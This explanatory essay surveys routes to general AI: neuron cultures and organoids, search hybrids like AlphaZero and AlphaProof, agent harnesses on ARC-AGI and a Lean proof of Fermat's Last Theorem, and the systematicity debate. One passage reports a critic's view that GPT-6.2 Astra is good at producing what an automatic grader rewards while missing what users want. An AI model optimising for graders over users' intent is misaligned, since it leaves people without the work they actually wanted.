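Scimex's *Cyborg brain in a dish can do maths* reports that Brainoware had to identify which of eight men was pronouncing a Japanese vowel, using 240 audio clips. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training, according to *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*. Brainoware also predicted the Hénon map, a short equation whose values look random. It was slightly less accurate at this than long short-term memory networks, a kind of ANN that was common before transformers.

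*Advanced Brain-on-a-Chip for Wetware Computing* reports that the output layer for the speech task used logistic regression, a standard method that turns weighted sums into probabilities. Researchers trained this layer on the correct answers, so the 78% accuracy came from the tissue and the software together. Brainoware is good evidence that living tissue can be a useful component, but much weaker evidence that it can learn a task.

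A more recent project trains the organoid itself to balance a virtual pole (UC Santa Cruz, 2026). After each attempt, a program compares the average balancing time over the last 5 attempts with the average over the last 20. If performance hasn't improved, a reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses which neurons to stimulate. The organoids' performance improved, but the training depended on the algorithm.

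### The CL1

Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, now sells a machine called the CL1. It holds about 200,000 human neurons and keeps them alive for six months. The company advertises it as needing "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks".

The most detailed results so far come from a much simpler task. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had cultures guide a simulated creature to food on a 6-by-6 grid. At each step, the software sends the culture pulses at one of three frequencies to indicate where the food's smell is strongest. When the frequencies range from 4 to 40 pulses a second, 4 means left, 22 means ahead, and 40 means right or behind. The creature turns left, goes forward or turns right, depending on which of three areas of the chip is most active. As in DishBrain, the culture receives regular pulses after good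 moves and random pulses after bad ones.

The team tried 1,296 combinations of settings, such as pulse frequency and strength, on 26 cultures for more than 4,000 hours. They kept 12. In a later stage, they measured how often the cultures chose the right action over five episodes of 30 steps:

| | First episode | Fifth episode |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of results | 39% | 53% |
| Best 10% | 35% | 42% |
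| Worst 1% | 21% | 16% |
| Best 1%, with the actions assigned to different areas | 32% | 29% |
| No cells | 7% | 9% |

Choosing at random would give 33%. The comparison with reassigned areas uses the same recordings and shows that the cells' activity had become suited to this particular layout. But picking the best results from many noisy trials also picks the luckiest ones, so 53% probably overstates what a typical culture can do even with good settings. Settings chosen in the first stage did also work on different cultures in the second. The next step would be to fix the final 12 settings in advance and report every result on new cultures.

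The cultures scored 1.18 to 1.25 times as high as a small ANN given the same number of steps to learn, and the ANN needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. This is again evidence that living neurons can learn from less data. But the cultures take longer to train. With the best settings, each step and its feedback take 6 to 12 seconds, so 150 steps take 15 to 30 minutes, while a computer could run the ANN's additional episodes in moments. A programmer could also solve most of the task with three rules: turn left if the smell is on the left, go forward if it is ahead, and otherwise turn right.

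Other demonstrations look more impressive, but it is harder to tell what the neurons contribute. In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of a CL1 playing *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote the software, warned in notes that the trainable program that decodes the spikes "tends to start becoming a policy head" (Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*). This means the program may learn to play the game without relying on the neurons. Cole included settings that let other people test this.

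The same test would be valuable for two projects from October 2026. In *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, Thompson (2026) reports that 15 linked CL1s divided tasks among themselves and became more accurate. In *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, Nield (2026) describes a robot that uses the company's technology.

Cortical Labs is also installing CL1s in racks. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026), 20 units have been running at the National University of Singapore since August, and 120 in Melbourne. At 200,000 neurons per unit, the Singapore rack has about 4 million neurons, but IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million. Nexithon Technologies notes that no published benchmark yet supports the claimed energy savings. Zhou and colleagues measured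 a typical CL1 at 22.7 watts, about as much as a human brain uses. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as "years or decades away" from challenging ordinary chips.

### From a culture to general AI

Human brains show that living neurons can support general intelligence. But these cultures are mostly thin layers of cells with no designed or evolved wiring plan. As with the billion-neuron machines, adding more neurons would not supply the missing structure and experience.

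A CL1 culture lasts months, while a person's education takes decades. DishBrain's cells also tolerated only about an hour and a half of testing at a time, probably because the chip warmed up and the liquid around them evaporated. Retention is currently a bigger obstacle than lifespan, because living longer would not help a culture that has to relearn Pong every day.

Getting information in and out is also slow. In the food task, the culture receives one of three signals every 6 to 12 seconds, which is about 1.6 bits per step. Specifying one token from a language model's vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so sending one would take one to two minutes at that rate. The electrodes could carry more, but the experimental chips had only 60 of them, or one for every few thousand neurons. Organoids are even harder to reach because flat electrodes touch only the neurons on the surface.

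Two cultures on identical chips can behave quite differently, since neurons settle in different places and not all of them become active. In DishBrain, a culture whose activity was too uneven never did better than the controls. Engineers can correct for some of this in software, but it can take a lot of work. Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations for a task with only three possible actions.

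Finally, nobody has shown a way to copy what a culture has learned. Engineers can duplicate a trained ANN exactly by copying its weights. A culture learns through changes in the strengths of its synapses, the shapes of its cells and their chemistry, but the electrodes record only spikes. Zhou and colleagues represent all of these changes with a single symbol in their equations, without modelling them individually. When a culture dies, its replacement has to mature on the chip for 60 days and then learn the task from the beginning.

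## Language models combined with search, tools and proof checkers

Engineers can copy a trained artificial network exactly, so they can run dozens of copies of one language model, give them tools, and check their work with ordinary programs. Such a system combines a large learned network with structure that engineers designed, but that structure is software, and the system runs on the processors data centres already use.

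### AlphaGo Zero and its search

Hybrids of neural networks and search are older than language models. AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a world champion. People supplied the rules and a search procedure, and the network learned to judge positions and moves.

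For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search uses both:

1. From the current position, it follows the move with the highest score, then does the same from the next position, until it reaches a position it has not examined.
2. The network evaluates that position.
3. The search adds the result to the running average of every move on the path.
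4. After many rounds (1,600 per move during training), the program plays the move that the search tried most often.

The score in step 1 is

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

where $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ the network's probability for it, $N$ the number of times the search has tried it, $N_{\text{total}}$ the number of tries for all moves together, and $c$ a constant. With $c = 1$ and 100 tries so far, three moves might compare like this:

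| Move | Network's probability | Tries | Average result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 79 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.40 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.633 |

The search tries C next, even though C has the worst average, because two tries are too few to rule it out. If the network rates the resulting position at −0.6, C's average drops to 0 and its score to about 0.25, so the search returns to A.

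The developers also tested the finished network without search, having it play the move it rated most probable. Its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, was 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program, so search clearly made the program much stronger. Under the usual Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind would win about one game in 210,000, though nobody has played enough games to check this.

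During training, the network had also learned much of the search's skill. After each game, the training algorithm adjusted the network to predict which moves the search had preferred and who had won. A better network improved the next search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. By the end, the network alone was nearly as strong as the complete AlphaGo of 2015 (3,144), which used search and had beaten the European champion.

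AlphaZero, the successor, applied the same method to chess and shogi. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it beat the chess program Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Each game still needed its own trained network and a complete set of rules. Few tasks outside games have rules exact enough for this kind of search.

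### Olympiad mathematics, with and without formal proofs

Mathematics has exact rules when it is written in a formal language. A *proof checker*, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms or from results already proved. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a textbook might write only 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). In Lean, the writer also has to apply the definition of "even", name a + b as the number whose double is the sum, and justify the equation. If the writer names ab instead, Lean rejects the proof.

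Google DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's method to Lean in a system called AlphaProof. A "position" is whatever remains to be proved, a "move" is a step written in Lean, and Lean rejects illegal moves. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry by combining a language model, which suggests additions to the diagram, with a program that deduces consequences from fixed rules. For example, suppose sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Drawing a line from A to the midpoint of BC splits the triangle into two smaller ones with matching sides, and the program can then finish the proof.

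At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in plain language, within the contestants' time limits. The work was divided very differently:

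| Part of the work | AlphaProof, 2024 | Language models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the problem formally | People did it by hand | Not needed |
| Exploring possible proofs | Designed search, guided by a network | The model, in its own written reasoning |
| Checking the proof | Lean, at every step | The model while working, then human graders |

Both companies had used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. A model trained this way can learn to try an approach, detect that it has failed and go back, whereas AlphaProof's designers had written this process into its search. Deep Think also used a procedure designed by people to explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. Still, the 2025 results are good evidence that a language model can do difficult mathematics without a formal proof system.

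Without Lean, however, expert graders had to check the plain-language olympiad proofs for subtle mistakes. This is manageable for six problems but much harder for a proof thousands of pages long.

### Proving Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Researchers also went back to using designed structure, this time around stronger models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's ARC-AGI contest, identifies "refinement loops" as the main theme. In such a loop, a program prompts a model for a solution, tests it, and returns the errors so that the model can produce a better one. The proof checker Lean is especially suited to this because its results do not depend on anyone's opinion.

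In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap that a reviewer found in his first version. Claude's task was to write a known proof in enough detail for the proof checker Lean to verify it, and Claude followed three other mathematicians' simplified version of Wiles's argument.

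Dozens of copies of Claude, working as agents on separate parts, did this in 11 days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. The result is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The agents produced about six billion tokens, roughly 460 for each finished line. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions about what to do next.

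The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. DAPLab (2026), Peng's research group, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Prove2Me helped in several ways:

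- It kept a map of which theorems depended on which others, so agents could choose what to prove next without remembering the whole project.
- It stored statements and proofs in separate files, which made compiling faster and reduced the computing resources needed.
- It kept a plain-language description of each theorem, so agents could find and reuse existing results.

The harness therefore contained a shared memory, a way to divide the work and an incorruptible checker, all designed by people. None of these could have proved a theorem in number theory. The model wrote the definitions and the proofs, and it was a general-purpose one, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. But the agents' failure without Prove2Me is good evidence that, at least for this model and a project this large, the coordination mattered too. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had repeated the run both ways,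 because the later attempt could also build on earlier work. (The failed attempts contributed about 7% of the substantive lines in the finished proof.)

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but it doesn't check whether that statement means what people intended. Anthropic therefore used another program to confirm that the theorem matched Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* also reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps marked to be filled in later.

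Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, called the result extraordinary. He also thought it revealed nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. That is fair, since Wiles's proof was already accepted. The run's length is more interesting as evidence about general AI. Agents that had never seen most of the intermediate theorems in Lean kept a project going for 11 days, although they were working in a field where a program could immediately check each step.

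### What the adapted ARC-AGI-3 harness changed

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have no checker of this kind, and the player has to discover even the goal. The harness still affects scores a great deal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapted one. It was the first model to reach 100%.

It would be easy to assume that the adapted harness contained some clever method for playing games. In fact it changed what the model could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the two differences, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

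- *Retained reasoning.* The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The adapted harness keeps the reasoning.
- *Compaction.* Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the official harness deleted the oldest part. The adapted one has the model's history summarised instead.

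With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. Neither change gives the model a search program, a tool or a hint about any game.

OpenAI argues that the adapted harness is the fairer test because it matches how the company trains and sells its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because the organisation believes a future AGI should manage with just the notes it chooses to keep. Both harnesses are reasonable, but they measure different things. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games, and few people would conclude that the person lacked general intelligence.

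How much each setting contributes is still unclear. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The last row casts doubt on retained reasoning as the explanation for the gap. The score still rose by more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to "none", which should leave little or no private reasoning to retain. The way the adapted harness handles the game's history may therefore matter more than the name "retained reasoning" suggests. A run with only one of the settings changed would settle the question, but ARC Prize has not reported one.

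The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws a stronger conclusion in its title than the scores support. Comparing models as well as harnesses gives a different picture:

| | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (semi-private games) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Changing the harness added 25 points for Sol and 37 for GPT-6 Astra. Replacing Sol with GPT-6 Astra added 49 points with the standard harness and 62 with the adapted one. The games were not the same, so these differences are approximate, but Sol's official score was even lower, at 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra also did much better with the poorer memory than Sol did with the better one. The harness let the stronger model use its abilities fully but did not give those abilities to the weaker model.

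### A smaller model with more structure

A well-designed harness can do much more for a smaller model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, without internet access. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. It then writes the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs to files, which remain available when its working memory fills up. The test games do not change the model's weights.

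This system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness. The result suggests that good external memory can make up for many of a smaller model's limitations, but the games and conditions differ, so it does not show that the smaller model is better.

For the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, separate agents write and test candidate programs for each puzzle, and another agent revises the results. The system scored 87.22%. Joffe and Eliasmith's vector-symbolic program could use only the operations its designers had written, whereas a language model can write whatever operation a puzzle seems to need.

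Frieder credits many design and training choices together rather than any single component. Some of the training used records of the agents working in the same software, so the network also learned to use its harness. That makes it hard to divide the credit between learning and design. Ranking the two might not mean much anyway, since the system needs the model to play and the files to retain what the model has discovered.

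### Marcus's claim of vindication

Gary Marcus sees such systems as support for neuro-symbolic AI. (Spaun's designers had tried to answer his doubts about whether neural networks can handle variables.) In 2025 he pointed to language models that write code and have an ordinary interpreter run it. The interpreter is symbolic, so a model that relies on one is a hybrid even if its developers don't call it that. This is a good point, and it also applies to models that use the proof checker Lean.

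A more striking example for Marcus was GPT-6 Astra, which wrote notes in its own compact notation while playing ARC-AGI-3. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced, and that the player was carrying nothing. Others listed planned moves in order or matched each control to its place on the screen. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic models of the world.

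In another test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. The designers of earlier hybrids had to supply these kinds of search and rules themselves.

But the model itself produced Astra's notation and maze solver, using abilities it had learned. They therefore support Marcus's view that symbols are useful for general intelligence. They are closer to evidence against the further claim that engineers have to build the symbolic part, because a sufficiently capable network built what it needed when it could write things down and run code. Marcus acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how Astra works, and calls the robustness of its symbolic models the key question.

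Case and Danger try to measure the symbolic contribution more directly in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network and searches for short programs that explain a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the 2026 leaderboard. The 2025 winning score was 24.03%, so the combination probably did better than either part, as Case and Danger conclude. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%. Better language models and the harnesses around them improved results much more than adding hand-built search to a weak neural system did.

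### How general the models are in late 2026

Results from ARC Prize show how quickly the leading models have pulled away from smaller ones on unfamiliar games:

| Model | Released or tested | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
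| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 78.1% | 5.8% |

The high scores on the games appear to come from adapted harnesses. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a related Google model, scored 97.5% with an adapted harness and 49.8% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2%.

The leading models also learn the games quickly. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this respect. This result weakens the argument that general AI needs a different kind of network because ordinary ones learn too slowly from new experience. It does not refute the argument, because Astra had an enormous amount of training before its first game.

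ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and does not claim that Astra has reached it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much ordinary work lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, with each task taking about 40 minutes. That performance is useful, but well below the scores on games and mathematics.

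Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds the same unevenness in daily use. GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing whatever an automatic grader would reward, but it often struggles to work out what the user wanted. A proof checker would not reveal that weakness, because a goal in Lean is already exact. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, accuses enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part must be true of the whole. Superhuman mathematics is a part of general intelligence, and inferring the whole from it does need separate evidence. But these models can already do a far wider range of things than any other system considered here, from Tianjic's bicycle to NVSA.

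These systems all run on conventional AI processors. Google reports in its Gemini model cards that it trained the models on its tensor processing units (TPUs), chips specialised for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks. Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that it uses TPUs, Amazon's similar Trainium chips and NVIDIA's GPUs. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it had trained and was running GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on NVIDIA's GB200 systems. These statements predate the newest models, but the chips they name are all digital processors that fetch weights from separate memory, and none uses spikes. Frieder's agents needed only one NVIDIA workstation GPU and had nine hours to play all the games. Frieder made the model fit on that GPU by removing some of its components and storing most of the rest at three bits per weight.

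## Whether general AI needs designed structure

The most general AI systems so far are language models with designed software around them. This could mean that general AI needs structure that people have designed, or only that today's models work better with it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists were debating a similar question decades before language models became useful. The case for designed structure has three premises:

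1. General intelligence involves recombining familiar parts in new ways.
2. Neural networks without built-in structure do not do this reliably.
3. Designed structure, such as explicit symbols and rules, makes it reliable.

Even if all three are true, general AI needs designed structure only if nothing else can make recombination reliable. Training might also do it.

### The systematicity argument

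Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, gave the best-known argument that thinking requires symbols with parts. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called *systematicity*. Native speakers differ in this from a traveller with a phrase book, who can memorise one sentence without being able to say anything else.

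Their explanation is that thoughts are built from reusable parts. If a mind has separate symbols for John, the girl and loving, and a rule for arranging them, then if it can form one of the two thoughts, it can also form the other. In the networks of the 1980s, units excited one another, with strengths that depended on how often things had occurred together. Such a network might learn both sentences, but it might just as easily learn only one.

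Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that giving the network a unit for each combination of a person and a role, such as "John as the one acting", does not fix the problem. For "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", the active units would represent John and Bill acting, Mary and Sally being acted on, loving, and hating. The same units would be active for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific units, such as "the one who loves Mary", would distinguish the two sentences, but a network would then need almost as many units as there are sentences.

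They also argued that a symbolic computer can be given more memory without any change to its program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections. This objection applies more to the networks of 1988 than to today's. A transformer can read a longer text with the same weights, up to a limit, and a harness can let it write to files of any length.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic machine. *Systematicity redux* explains the dilemma this creates for anyone who sees networks as a rival to the symbolic theory of mind. A network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory, but one that explains it by implementing symbols is not a rival. This matters a great deal to psychologists, but an engineer could accept either kind of network as long as it worked. Fodor and Pylyshyn's concession also leaves a gap in the case for *designed* structure,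 because a network might acquire its symbols through training.

Paul Smolensky replied that the argument overlooked distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units stands for each thing. His method, the *tensor product*, multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in the vector for its role. Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved one is (0, 1). Adding up the products gives

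$$\text{John loves the girl} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{the girl loves John} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Smolensky's method represents a relation such as "loves" as a matrix, with the lover in the first column and the loved one in the second. Spaun's binding operation also links items to roles, but its result is a vector no longer than the originals. Smolensky's method is a good answer to the claim that networks cannot represent structure. But people designed the binding in both cases, so neither shows that a network would learn to do it.

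In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) objected to the field's reliance on ever-larger training sets and more computing power. He proposed that engineers build a hybrid architecture with large-scale knowledge, some of it abstract and causal, along with methods of reasoning and internal models of the world. The systematicity argument concerns how a system combines its ideas, not how many it starts with, so it cannot justify the whole proposal.

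### Learning to "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, tested directly whether networks recombine words. Their test, SCAN, uses a miniature language of commands, which a network has to translate into actions:

| Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |

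The recurrent networks read a command one word at a time and then produced the actions one at a time. They did almost perfectly when tested on randomly chosen commands that were missing from their training.

In a harder version, the training data included "jump" only as a single-word command, alongside other commands such as "run", "run twice" and "walk and look". The networks then had to carry out "jump twice". A person who knew that "run twice" means RUN RUN would answer JUMP JUMP. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks averaged 12.5% on this version, compared with 100% on the random one. The paper concludes that they generalise by similarity and do not learn the rule.

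Convolutional networks did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any rule either. In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019), the same kind of network did almost perfectly when the new phrase was "turn left" instead of "jump", probably because it had already seen left turns as part of other commands, such as "walk left".

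SCAN is a harsh test for a network that starts from random weights, because a network that sees "jump" only by itself has no way to know that "twice" can follow it. People expect this because they already know how verbs are used. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, also found that SCAN does not always measure the ability it was meant to. When they reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions, networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well.

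In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that training alone could supply much of neural networks' missing ability to combine familiar words in new ways. They trained a standard transformer, with no added symbols or rules, on exercises that each introduced a few made-up words and asked for the meaning of a new combination. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue one and "dax fep" means three red circles, then "lug fep" should mean three blue ones. The words changed meaning from one exercise to the next, so the network could not succeed by memorising them and had to learn how to combine whatever words it was given.

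The network became about as accurate as people on these exercises. With similar training on SCAN, it got more than 99% of the new "jump" commands right. It still failed on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any it had practised.

This is strong evidence that an ordinary network can learn to recombine words, at least in small artificial languages. But Lake and Baroni designed the exercises to teach exactly this skill, so human design still mattered, but in the training rather than the network. Language models do not depend on special exercises in the same way, since ordinary text combines words in an enormous variety of ways. GPT-6 Astra's notation for unfamiliar games would be very hard to explain if the model could not recombine what it had learned.

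### Easy questions, asked again and again

A network that can recombine ideas may still do so unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. The models had no tools and gave one reply to each question, so the results describe the models without a harness.

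The questions come in groups of four, which set the same kind of task with different names, wording or pictures. Each model answered every question six times. The main score estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in a row. If a model got $c$ of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all correct is

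$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

This is 1 with six correct answers and 5/15, or one third, with five. A model therefore loses two-thirds of its score on that group for a single mistake, even if it answers the other three questions correctly.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. On average, about half of the lost points came from questions the models got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions they got right only some of the time. A harness that asks several times and takes the most common answer could reduce errors on the second group but not the first. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, was almost fully consistent and lost points mainly on roughly a dozen questions that it nearly always got wrong.

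The scores by category are more informative about designed structure. These are the stricter scores for two of the leading models, at their highest tested reasoning effort and at low effort:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | GPT-6.2 Astra, low | Gemini 4 Carbon, highest | Gemini 4 Carbon, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and symbol manipulation | 98.3% | 57.2% | 97.5% | 55.1% |
| Reasoning and language | 88.9% | 88.9% | 83.7% | 63.1% |
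| Position and space | 90.1% | 72.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
| Vision | 90.2% | 83.7% | 69.9% | 66.8% |

Both models did best in the category that includes reordering text, following strict formatting instructions, and manipulating symbols by rule while ignoring what they mean. If networks could not apply rules reliably, they should do worst here. The models did need to reason first, and they lost more than 40 points without much reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 204 tokens of reasoning per answer across the whole test. The models therefore need somewhere to write down intermediate steps, but they learned what to write there.

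### Would rules fix the errors?

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Images accompany 58% of the questions, so perception would be a large source of errors even if images were no harder than text. (Another AI model assigned the causes, so the percentages are approximate, although a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases.)

Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). The rule for counting is trivial, but deciding what to count is hard, especially when one object partly hides another, as with keys bunched on a ring. More reasoning raised the average counting score by only 1.9 points. Symbolic rules would inherit the same errors, just as NVSA's rules can only work with its vision network's output. A tool for enlarging part of an image might be more useful, but Kelly and colleagues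 did not test one.

In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or overlooked a changed detail in a familiar puzzle and solved the usual version. These errors do look like pattern matching instead of reasoning, but a rule-based solver would make them too unless something first read the changed detail correctly and passed it on.

Rules would clearly help with step-by-step text procedures, such as editing a string of letters. Models slipped during these procedures in 132 cases, and in 42 of those the model worked out the right result but wrote down a different answer. An ordinary program would make none of these mistakes. However, 111 of the 132 cases came from the smallest models, so larger models already need this help much less.

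One result is closer to a failure of systematicity. When the 12 best models made errors in a group of four questions, the errors were usually confined to one question. On one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three versions combined. Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect anyone who understood the task to manage all four. But the versions can use different pictures, and one may be harder to see. A more direct test would use the same picture and swap only the objects in the question.

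All these error rates are probably higher than they would be on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong.

People also made mistakes, correctly answering 90.8% of the 136 original questions (one for each group), a lower score than the best models got. If their errors were independent, people would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time ($0.908^{16} \approx 0.21$). The real figure is probably higher, because someone who understands a question will usually get it right again, but nobody gave people the repeated test.

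*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a related experiment in which people answered, for a second time, everyday reasoning questions they had got wrong. In one question, Ali faces Chicago and then turns right, and the reader has to say where Chicago now is relative to Ali. People's first and second answers were only moderately consistent. If people count as generally intelligent, near-perfect consistency cannot be a requirement for general AI, even if it is desirable in a product.

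### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, believes that building in human knowledge is a mistake. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases this on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
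4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which applies more computing power to search and learning.

In 1997, a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders. Sutton concludes that people should build in only methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered. He advises against building in simple ideas about space, objects or multiple agents.

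These examples show that built-in knowledge often loses, but not that it always will. Sutton chose them from a period when computing power became exponentially cheaper. If that trend slows, built-in knowledge could remain useful for longer.

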